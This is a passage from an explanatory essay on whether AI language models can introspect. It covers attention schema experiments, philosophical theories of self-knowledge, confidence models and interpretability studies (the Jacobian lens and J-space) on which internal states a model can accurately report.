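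In principle, the agent could have found the window without the second grid by looking for a patch without noise, but this is harder than it sounds. By chance, about 2% of noisy 3-by-3 patches contain no more than one black pixel, and the grid has 64 places for a patch, so on average more than one noisy patch per frame looks like the window. The experiment shows that a network can benefit greatly from a direct record of where its attention is. But Wilterson and Graziano supplied the record and kept it accurate, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would build one for itself.

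### When an agent builds its own schema

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, studied that question using a modified version of the game. Their agent also had a second grid with a black 3-by-3 square on it, but the square no longer followed the attention window. It started in the same position, and at each step the agent could move it down, down and left, or down and right. The rewards did not encourage the agent to keep the square near the window. The agent had no memory of earlier frames, so the square was one of the few places it could store information.

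They compared the trained agent with versions that lacked the square or could not use it properly, and with an agent whose square always copied the window.

| Agent | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with a square it could move | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moving at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
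| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with an exact copy of the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent clearly depended on the square. To test whether the square carried information about attention, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the window's position from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. With a square that moved at random, accuracy was still 40%, partly because the square and the window started together and both moved down one row per step. A network given only the noisy picture found the window 60% of the time, and adding the square raised this to 81%.

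So the agent had learned to keep track of its attention. The square often sat in a different column from the window and gave only a hint, which the agent combined with what it could see. An exact copy of the window brought no significant improvement. If this carries over to people, a schema good enough for control could be a poor basis for detailed reports, because control may never require the details. Piefke and colleagues suggest that people, too, may be aware of only partial information about their attention.

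The experimenters also varied the noise, and the square was most useful when pixels had a 50% chance of turning black. With no noise, the agent could see the ball anywhere. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was easy to see, so the agent hardly needed a record of its position. An attention schema is therefore most useful when attention matters for the task and the agent can't work out from its input where its attention is. The study shows less about whether a schema would develop without help, because the experimenters gave the agent a square of the right size, placed it correctly and restricted how it could move.

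### Predicting other agents

If the brain has a model of its own attention, it might use the same mechanisms to predict what others will attend to and do. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in games that require cooperation. Their agents had transformer-style attention, which selected parts of what the agent saw, and most of them also had a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. Another network chose the actions.

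They compared five ways of connecting these parts. The first used attention without a recurrent network. In the second, the recurrent network processed the scene and attention then selected from the result. The third reversed this order, and the fourth ran both processes in parallel. In the fifth, which represents the attention schema theory, the recurrent network learned to predict the output of attention and also produced a mask of ones and zeros that switched individual attention scores on or off.

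In a game where a team had to avoid moving ghosts, the schema design earned the highest rewards over ten training runs, both in the familiar setting and in a changed one. It also did best when two agents had to clean a maze together. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". Agents did better when the mask controlled attention itself than when it was moved to control the output of attention or the choice of action. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the recurrent network had learned to represent the other agents' attention, so better teamwork might have come from better control of each agent's own attention.

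In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested more directly how well others' attention can be judged. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a spotlight move over a picture and said whether it followed someone's real eye movements or visited the same places in random order. People did better than chance, so they must know something about how attention normally moves.

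For the network version, Farrell and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without a schema adapted from Liu's design. Networks with a schema had to predict their own attention as well as classify pictures of objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of the records. A second network, the receiver, learned to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. Only the receiver's final classification stage could still change, so it had to rely on what it had learned from the pictures.

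| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A schema in the receiver helped a little, or by about ten percentage points if the sender also had one. A schema in the sender helped much more. Networks with a schema were no better at classifying pictures or at learning a second set, so the benefit did not come from a general gain in ability.

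Farrell and colleagues conclude that learning to predict its own attention makes a network easier for others to interpret, but the mask could also explain the result. The schema networks also had this mask, which set some attention scores to zero, and the experimenters recorded the scores after masking. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a record with a regular pattern of zeros. The study compared only networks with the whole schema and networks with none of it, so it can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of self-prediction.

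In a last experiment, two networks took turns colouring the same image. They earned a joint reward on each turn,

$$R = \frac{0.5\, n_{\text{new}}}{1 + 1.7\, n_{\text{overlap}}}$$

where the numerator counts newly coloured pixels and the denominator counts pixels that both had chosen. By this formula, 100 new pixels earn 50 points without an overlap but only about 18.5 with a single one, so each network gains by predicting its partner's choice. Averaged over training, pairs with two schemas earned 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without a schema 1.76.

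In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made a network more predictable to its partner. But a partner that colours very little is easy to avoid with or without a schema, so the pattern is weak evidence about attention.

### Objections to the theory

Many critics object that the theory explains why people say they are conscious, but not why they are conscious. Graziano agrees that his theory explains how a brain comes to claim that it has experience, but he thinks rival theories have a gap of their own. Graziano (2024) argues in *Illusionism Big and Small* that if neurons generate a feeling, the feeling must in turn affect neurons, or it could not be the reason people say they have it. No one has found a mechanism by which neurons detect feelings.

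This is a good argument against the view that experience is something beyond brain activity. It is weaker against the view that experience is a kind of brain activity, since brain activity can cause speech. Whichever view is correct, the theory could be right about where reports of attention come from.

Daniel Dennett, Keith Frankish and others hold that consciousness is an illusion, and they ask why Graziano is reluctant to call it one. He prefers "caricature" because a caricature distorts something real. An arm schema is not an illusion merely because it is simplified. For awareness, the real thing being simplified is attention.

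The most common objection concerns why the theory singles out attention. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the brain might have a general "representation schema" that gives rise to claims about consciousness. Graziano answers that people report experiencing what the brain attends to, not everything it represents. His answer depends on how broadly one defines attention. Critics point out that people seem to be aware of objects at the edge of vision while attending to something else. Graziano replies that they are probably also attending to those objects to some degree. Unless experimenters measure attention independently, as Webb and colleagues did with response times, that reply could protect the theory from any counterexample.

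The philosopher François Kammerer asks why a model that merely leaves out the physical details of attention would lead people to describe awareness as non-physical, when they could just as well regard it as a thing whose weight and size they don't yet know. Graziano compares this with touch. A tap on the shoulder has no taste, and people don't wonder what it tastes like, because the brain's model of touch has no place for taste. In his view, weight and hardness are irrelevant to awareness in the same way. The analogy shows that a property missing from a model can seem irrelevant, but it doesn't explain why this happens with attention and not with other things that people only partly understand.

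### From a schema to a verbal report

The agents in these experiments moved windows, classified pictures, and coloured pixels. The experiments support the claim that an attention schema helps with control and, less firmly, that it helps with prediction. But none of the agents described its attention in words, so they do not test whether an agent can use its schema to report its attention accurately.

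That step is harder to establish in a language model than in a person. Graziano reasons that a brain can't make a claim unless it contains the information on which the claim is based. In a language model, the training text may supply that information. Graziano gives a related example of a child who plays at being a puppy. She can say "I'm a puppy" because she knows what puppies do, but her body schema and memories still represent her as a girl. The invoice agent may likewise be able to report on its attention without having a model of it.

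A standard transformer has no component designed to represent its own attention, but a way to do so could develop in training. The results of Piefke and colleagues suggest that this is most likely when a task depends on which information the model is using and the content itself doesn't show which. That might be true for an agent that has to distinguish the user's instructions from similar text in a web page.

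To show that such a representation is a schema, researchers would need to find activations that usually match what the model has selected but sometimes misrepresent it, and that help control what it selects next. To show that a report depends on the representation, they would need to alter those activations and check whether the agent reports attending to something else. *Illusionism Big and Small* classes the attention schema theory as a higher-order theory, because the brain's model of attention represents another of the brain's processes. Some theorists deny that an accurate report needs any such representation.

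## Whether an accurate report needs a monitoring representation

Lindsey's fourth criterion requires a monitoring representation, in which a system represents one of its internal states as its own. An invoice agent could hold the content of the error message in its activations without such a representation, but with one it would also hold something like "the error message is what I am working on". Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people need these representations to know their own minds, and researchers who study language models now disagree about whether models do. The answer affects what we can conclude from an accurate self-report. If accuracy requires monitoring, a model that reliably describes its own states must have some way of tracking them. Otherwise, its reliable descriptions could come from the same processing that produces the rest of its text.

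### Inner sense and higher-order thought

In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as an inner sense. In his account, one part of the brain scans other parts, much as vision scans the surroundings, and produces beliefs about what it finds. The scanner is separate from the state it scans, so the scan can go wrong, which explains how people can be mistaken about their own minds.

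David Rosenthal's higher-order theory includes a more direct argument about reports, based on the difference between expressing a mental state and reporting it. A person who says "it's raining" expresses a belief about the weather, while a person who says "I believe it's raining" reports having that belief. In Rosenthal's view, a sincere statement expresses a thought with the same content. The thought behind "I believe it's raining" must then be about a belief, so nobody can sincerely report a belief without having a thought about it. This argument is hard to apply to a language model, because the model has learned from people how to phrase such reports and might produce the sentence without any corresponding thought.

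Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 that people have a monitoring mechanism, separate from the abilities they use to understand other people. For beliefs, the mechanism copies the content of a belief, such as "the invoice total is wrong", and adds a prefix to form a new belief, "I believe that the invoice total is wrong". If monitoring is this simple, a network could do it with very little machinery, which researchers could easily overlook. Singh and colleagues place all three accounts in one family because each involves a process distinct from the thinking it is about.

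Graziano's premise that a brain can claim only what it contains information about is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify what that information has to be. For a report to change whenever a state changes, something in the system must vary with the state, and that can be the state itself. The premise therefore supports the need for a monitoring representation only when a claim requires more information than the state contains.

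### Putting a state into words

In Lindsey's "love" example, a model says "I am thinking about love" only because an experimenter is stimulating neurons that push it towards saying "love". The sentence is accurate, and it depends on the stimulated state through activity inside the network. It fails only the fourth criterion, because the model put the state into words without first representing itself as being in that state.

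A model that only translates can't distinguish between different relations to the same content. If the experimenter applies the same stimulation and asks, "What are you trying not to think about?", the model might answer, "I am trying not to think about love." If asked, "What did the user mention?", it might answer "love" again. Both answers could be false. The original answer was true only because the question asked for whatever content was active.

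Lindsey therefore prefers questions that a model can't answer by translation alone. When a model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, a tendency to say "love" doesn't push it toward either "yes" or "no". Lindsey argues that if the model says "yes" only when an experimenter has planted a thought, it must have represented some fact about that thought, perhaps only that it was unusual in the context. He offers such answers as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

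This improves on the "love" example because the answer requires a further step of processing. But the model may represent only that something is odd, which could be about the prompt just as well as about the model. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, open models did not reliably distinguish planted concepts from prompts that pushed them towards a topic.

### Answering by looking at the world

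People can answer some questions about their minds without examining their minds. *Eyes Directed Outwards* (Conlan, Merlo and Wright, 2020) begins with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. When someone is asked whether they think there will be a third world war, they consider the same facts about the world as they would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency".

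Byrne (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, treats the procedure as an inference from "there will be a third world war" to "I believe that there will be a third world war". This looks like a terrible argument, because the fact that a war is coming is no evidence that any particular person believes it, and there are countless truths that a given person has never considered. Baker, in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, explains Byrne's answer, which treats the inference as following the rule "if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*". People can reason only from premises they accept, so anyone who follows the rule arrives at a true belief about what they believe. Even someone who wrongly thinks that war is coming will correctly conclude that they believe it.

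According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process counts as introspection only if it is aimed at judgments about the mind, and not directly at affairs outside it. Byrne's rule can meet this condition because its conclusion is about a belief, although its premise is about the world. The rule closely resembles Nichols and Stich's mechanism, since both lead from *p* to "I believe that *p*". They differ in that Nichols and Stich's mechanism detects the belief, while a thinker following Byrne's rule uses the belief's content as a premise. That difference could be hard to find in a neural network, because on either account researchers would see activations for *p* followed by activations for "I believe that *p*".

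Baker points out that transparency looks most plausible for belief, because a person's beliefs are their picture of the world. Nobody can find out what they intend to do just by checking how the world is. Transparency is also unreliable about past thoughts. If someone asks the invoice agent, "When you edited line 12, did you think the tax rate was wrong?", the agent can check the rate and reach a verdict now, but it may never have considered the rate while it was editing.

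### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2011 that people learn about most of their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to interpret others. They usually have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it. His view fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people's explanations of their own responses often match those of observers.

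Carruthers and Byrne both accept that self-knowledge involves thoughts about oneself, but they deny that a dedicated monitoring mechanism has to produce those thoughts. In a language model, such a thought might first exist as a sentence in its output. The model could read its earlier output, generate "I was probably guessing", and use that sentence in later steps, without having represented its own guessing before it wrote the sentence.

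In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) develop a similar account for language models. Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this definition to two exchanges with Google's Gemini models.

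In one example from Comșa and Shanahan, a model wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Some of its other statements could loosely correspond to events in the network. For instance, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might refer to activations that represent those characteristics. But they conclude that the model was most likely imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

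The other exchange concerned sampling temperature. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. It did better when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants first and then judge the setting from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly judged that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgement. They offer the exchanges as illustrations and make no claim about how often such answers are right.

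These answers fail Lindsey's internality criterion because the causal link runs through text that anyone can read. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares them to the inference of a person who rereads a paragraph they have just written and concludes that they were anxious. The inference may be correct, but the person could have drawn the same kind of inference from a paragraph by anyone else.

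Zakharova also objects that the lightweight account covers too much. A smart heating system tracks the temperature of each room, adjusts itself and sends readings to the owner's phone, yet nobody thinks it introspects. This is a good reason not to treat every accurate self-report as evidence of a mind, but it gives a supervisor no reason to distrust such reports, since the heating system's readings are useful whether or not they count as introspection.

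### The objection that there is no lasting subject

Zakharova's most basic objection is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it. A person who notices their anger and then describes it has to be the same subject at both moments. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person persists through the right kind of causal connections between earlier and later psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. A language model produces each step of a conversation in a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre. She argues that only the text of the conversation connects these events, and that this is not enough for a subject to persist. On her view, a model that talks about its experiences is like a character in a novel who keeps a diary, in that nobody is introspecting, however vivid the entries are.

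Comșa and Shanahan anticipate part of this problem. One model could take over another's conversation and continue it as if it had written the earlier replies, so they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response, which they treat as the act of one entity. Zakharova acknowledges the more radical reply that a subject lasting for a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers) could conceivably introspect.

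A simpler reply is that an accurate, grounded report needs a causal connection between the state and the report. In a transformer, text provides one such connection, and attention heads can provide another by drawing on activations from earlier positions. If the software discards those activations, the same model can recompute them from the same text, apart from small numerical differences. Running the steps on different machines doesn't break this connection. A report can be true without settling whether the connection is enough for a subject in Parfit's sense.

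The objection matters in practice when the connection actually breaks. Some agent software switches models partway through a task or replaces a long history with a short summary. If a new model then writes "I focused on the error message", it is describing another network's states from the text alone. A reader can check whether the report could be introspective by looking at how the software handled the switch.

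Zakharova adds that a model judging its temperature from text can misidentify whose temperature it is judging, because another model might have written the text. People can't make this mistake about feeling hungry. As the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than the output of others. In the temperature test by Song, Lederman and colleagues, they did not.

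A report based on activations can make this mistake even though a network has access only to its own activations, because language models represent many people's states besides their own. An active representation of anger may be of a story character's anger or a complaining user's. A model that simply put it into words could say "I am angry" when the anger was someone else's. The report would be more accurate if the model also represented whether the state was its own.

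### Why privileged access may not be enough

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and something more. They define privileged access in terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much one quantity tells an observer about another. If *t* is the text, *h*(*t*) the activations it produces and *y* the correct label, then a test of privileged access needs

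$$I(t;y)\ \text{low} \quad\text{and}\quad I(h(t);y)\ \text{high}$$

An undisturbed network with fixed weights can't meet this condition if the condition is taken literally, because the text determines the activations, so they can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. As Singh and colleagues explain, the activations carry information about how this particular network processes the text. The condition therefore makes sense relative to an observer who doesn't have the network or lacks the compute to run it. The condition is easier to meet when an experimenter plants a concept in the activations, because the text no longer determines the network's state.

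Their main argument is a comparison with sentiment classification. Suppose a model reads a film review and answers "positive". It computes this answer from its activations, as it does every answer, and nobody concludes that it has introspected on its representation of the review. Now suppose the correct label is some obscure property of the same activations. The task looks introspective to researchers because they can't read the answer off the text, but the model may be doing the same sort of thing as when it classified the review.

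For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues require a second-order process, whose input is a representation of another of the system's computations. This must mean more than using another computation's result, such as "the review is positive", because every layer of a transformer does that. A layer that receives "the evidence for a positive review was mixed" comes closer to what they require, because it has information about how the network reached the result. But that information could also be a fact about the review, which may praise the acting and criticise the plot.

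They conclude that behaviour alone can't establish a second-order process, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it. An intervention that disrupted a model's reports about a task without affecting its performance would be better evidence. But disrupting a mere readout could have the same effect, so researchers would still need to show that the disrupted component represented the computation.

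They treat the ability to tell planted activations from ones caused by a prompt as a minimal requirement for second-order processing, which seems too demanding. A person can know that they are hungry without knowing whether a drug or the smell of bread caused the hunger. Likewise, a system that can't identify the cause of a state may still have registered the state.

The comparison with sentiment also doesn't count against the weaker accounts. A direct readout of an internal state can satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition and meet Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality. Singh and colleagues direct their argument at claims that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states, and they regard inferential self-knowledge as comparatively easy to achieve. A supervisor may be satisfied with the easier kind if the readout is reliable and answers the question they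 asked.

### What the output of an attention head leaves out

For some questions, a readout of the content can't be enough. Take an attention head that mixes information from the error message, the code and the list of invoices, with value vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). On one run the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the output is

$$0.4\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

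On another run the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

$$0.1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.8\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

The invoices got a fifth of the weight on the first run and four fifths on the second, but this head passed the same vector to the rest of the network both times. Any weights of the form (*a*, *a*, 1 − 2*a*), with *a* between 0 and 0.5, produce that vector. A later component that has only this output can't recover how the head distributed its attention, however good it is at putting vectors into words.

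Exact ties like this one will be rare in a real network, but the underlying problem is common. To recover the attention weights from this head's output, a component would need access to the value vectors and would have to separate that output from everything else in the residual stream.

The information might still be available from another head that has the same pattern of weights but different values. If that head's values for the three items were 0, 0 and 1, its output would equal the weight on the invoices, which is 0.2 on the first run and 0.8 on the second. But each head computes its own weights, so this only helps if the two heads share a pattern.

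The network could also reconstruct the attention weights by recomputing them. The earlier tokens remain available, so later layers could compare them again and estimate which ones the head weighted most heavily. The estimate would be right only if the later comparison used much the same query and keys as the original.

Finally, the head could leave a record. Suppose each value vector has a third number, which is 1 if the item is an invoice and 0 if it isn't. The vectors become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). The outputs are then (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and a later layer can detect the difference. Training might produce such a record if the model needed it, for instance to keep track of which document a claim came from. The record would have to last until someone asked about it, and the components that produce the report would have to use it.

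Even a perfect record of one attention head would contain little information about the agent's attention as a whole. An attention schema would have to summarise many such records in a form the model could use.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy

If a person is usually right when they feel sure and often wrong when they don't, that doesn't necessarily mean they are monitoring how well they made the decision, even though someone who says "I'm fairly sure" seems to be assessing their own judgement. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw explained why in 2017 by comparing first-order and second-order models of confidence.

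In a first-order model, one piece of evidence determines both the decision and the confidence. Suppose a person has to say whether a patch of dots is moving left or right, and both directions are equally likely. Let the true direction be −1 for left and +1 for right. The person's evidence *x* is this number plus random noise with standard deviation σ. They choose "right" if *x* is positive and "left" if it is negative. The probability that they are correct is

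$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|x|/\sigma^2}}$$

If σ is 1, evidence of 0.2 gives a confidence of 60%, and evidence of 1.5 gives 95%. Over many trials, decisions made with 95% confidence will be right much more often than those made with 60%. So confidence tracks accuracy, although it depends only on the evidence about the dots and nothing in the model represents the decision process.

A language model could do the same. It already computes a probability for each possible next token. If it were trained to output "I'm sure" when one answer had a very high probability and "I'm not sure" when the probabilities were close, its statements could be accurate and grounded without any second-order process. Singh and colleagues likewise warn that a correlation between confidence and accuracy can arise from first-order evidence.

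A pure first-order model can't detect its own errors. It always chooses the option its evidence favours, so its confidence never falls below 50%. But people sometimes press a key and know at once that it was the wrong one. Fleming and Daw's second-order model allows for this by using separate evidence to evaluate the decision. Both sets of evidence are noisy, and they may share some of that noise.

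Suppose the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 1 in each system. The decision system is correct about 84% of the time, so when it chooses "right", the odds that it is correct are about 5.3 to 1. If the evaluating system's own evidence is −1.5, which points to the left, those odds are multiplied by *e*⁻³, or about 0.05. This lowers them to 0.26 to 1, a confidence of 21%, so the person who pressed "right" thinks it was probably a mistake.

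Fleming and Daw point out that this calculation is equivalent to judging someone else's decision. An observer would make the same calculation if they saw a stranger choose "right", knew how reliable the stranger was and had their own view of the dots. Second-order confidence is therefore compatible with Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves the way they interpret others.

Error detection doesn't prove monitoring either, because a person may receive more information after responding and change their mind. Results that separate confidence from performance are stronger evidence. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that two people can be equally accurate at a task yet differ markedly in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. Disturbing certain prefrontal regions can also impair people's confidence judgements without affecting how well they do the task.

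### Which questions need information about the processing

Whether an agent needs a monitoring representation to report accurately depends on what it is asked. The invoice agent could answer some questions truthfully from the content of its states, but others require information about how it used that content.

| Question to the agent | What a true answer depends on |
| --- | --- |
| "What are you thinking of?" | The content that is active |
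| "Do you think the total is wrong?" | A judgement about the total |
| "How sure are you?" | The strength of the evidence for the answer |
| "Did you intend that?" | What the agent was set to do before it acted |
| "How strongly did you attend to the message?" | How the message competed with other content |

A model can correctly answer "What are you thinking of?" by translating a state into words, as in the "love" example, because the question is about content. It needs to do more than translate only if it also represents other people's thoughts and has to avoid reporting them as its own. "Do you think the total is wrong?" is transparent in Evans's sense, because the agent can answer by checking the total. First-order evidence is often enough to answer "How sure are you?", but not if the agent has to recognise a mistake that its original evidence supported.

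To answer "Did you intend that?", a model needs information about its earlier state and has to compare it with what happened. Lindsey tested this by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asking whether the model had intended it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before that point, the model said it had intended the word. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. The model therefore used information about its processing, but that information need not have been a representation of an intention. A language model already predicts each next token, so checking whether it had predicted "bread" might be enough.

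"How strongly did you attend to the message?" is the hardest of these questions to answer from content, because the agent could quote the message perfectly whether it had dominated the work or barely affected it. To answer accurately, the agent needs a record of how the message competed with other content, or a way to reconstruct that competition. Without either, it can still infer an answer from its written work, as an outside reader would, and may sound just as confident.

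## Which internal contents a language model can put into words

A model can report an internal state only if the state is in a form that can affect its words, and much of what a model uses may not be in such a form. For instance, a model can choose an adjective where the grammar calls for one without any activation that would lead it to say "adjective". Researchers at Anthropic have developed a method called the Jacobian lens to find the representations that a model could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that these representations make up a small part of the model's activations, but that the model relies on them when it names what it has in mind and when it reasons in several steps without writing them down.

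### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the residual stream at one token position in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. These vectors determine the model's output. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. A matrix called the Jacobian contains how much each number in a final-layer vector shifts for each unit of change in each number in the middle-layer vector.

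Gurnee and colleagues calculate this matrix at many positions in 1,000 pieces of text and take the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with the subscripts ℓ and *t* is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and 𝔼 stands for the average. To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged matrix and then treat the result as if it were a final-layer vector:

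$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"norm" rescales the vector, and *W_U* is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores give a ranked list of words that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context.

Averaging across contexts separates the concept a representation stands for from how the model uses it in a single context. For example, a representation of France might raise the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten contexts. In one of them, a question about capitals, it also raises the score of "Paris" by 4. Someone who looked only at that context would label the representation "Paris". The averages over all ten are 1 for "France" and 0.4 for "Paris", so the averaged lens correctly labels it "France".

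Two older methods also turn middle-layer activations into lists of words. The logit lens leaves out the Jacobian and applies the final conversion directly, which works in late layers but mostly produces noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the eventual answer and miss the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on every set, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

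One such prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. When the experimenters replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the model answered "6". The lens had therefore found a concept the model was using.

### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a sum of enough lens vectors could reproduce any activation at all. To make the idea of a special set of contents meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few lens vectors at a time, each with a weight that can't be negative. An activation then splits into two parts:

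$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

The vectors *v* are lens vectors, *S* is the set chosen to fit the activation best, and *k* is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all such short sums. The sum is the J-space part of the activation, and *r* is the remainder.

The J-space shares its units with the remainder, so it is not a separate group of neurons. In Sonnet 4.5, it has meaningful contents only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers turn into predictions of the next token.

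### Testing whether reports depend on it

In a simple test, the experimenters asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model said "Soccer". They then swapped two lens vectors,

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where *V* holds the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", *c* holds the amounts of each in the activation, and σ exchanges the two amounts. Everything else in the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model said that it had thought of rugby.

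The method nearly guarantees this result, since it selects vectors for their effect on the model's words. Other representations of soccer might have had the same effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size.

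| What the experimenters swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
| --- | --- |
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The 5% could mean that the model can also report a little from outside the J-space, or that later layers recognised the concept in the remainder and wrote it back into the J-space, from which the model then reported it. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters ran the model undisturbed and recorded how strongly each relevant lens vector was present at every position and layer. They then repeated the swap of the remainder while holding those amounts at their recorded values, a procedure called clamping. The remaining effect fell to zero, so it had depended on the J-space.

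Scaling the two parts to equal size enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. With 6.5% of the variance, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is nearly as long as the whole. The table therefore shows which directions have more effect at equal size, not how much each contributes without intervention. The sport experiment partly addresses this limitation because it exchanged amounts that were already present.

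In a variant of Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, Gurnee and colleagues also planted lens vectors while the model was reading a question about whether it had an injected thought. They started the model's answer with a claim to have detected something and let the model name the thought. Without a planted vector, its most likely choice was "elephant". With the vector for "lightning", it named lightning, but only at the point where the answer called for the thought. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked nearly as well as pure lens vectors, while the remainders rarely produced a report even at several times the strength. Because the answer already claimed a detection, this experiment tests only whether the model can name a planted concept, not whether it can detect one.

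Questions like the one about the spider give better evidence that the J-space does more than prepare words. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the experimenters built a representation of that step without using the lens. Swapping the J-space part of this representation changed the final answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% with clamping. The model depended on the representation that would have let it say the intermediate word, even though it never had to say it.

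### What enters the J-space

An instruction can bring a concept into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the top lens word across several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at that point and "seven" in later layers. The copied sentence contained no sign of either task.

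Much of this effect may not be deliberate control, because just mentioning the concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as a mention did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The best evidence for control is that the rate fell well below that for a mention when the prompt called the concept irrelevant to the task.

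An instruction can also change the label a model gives something while leaving most of the model's representation of it unchanged. When the experimenters told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. A separate measure of whether the activations represented Python code, with the J-space part removed, hardly changed, although real Python code did change it.

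The question a model is asked can affect its J-space even if the question names no concept to think about. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The model used the grammatical information both times, but words for it appeared in the J-space only when the model was asked about grammar.

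The same pattern held for line length. A model that continues text with fixed line widths has to track the number of characters. When it simply continued one such passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When asked for the line's length, it answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. Results were similar across eleven passages.

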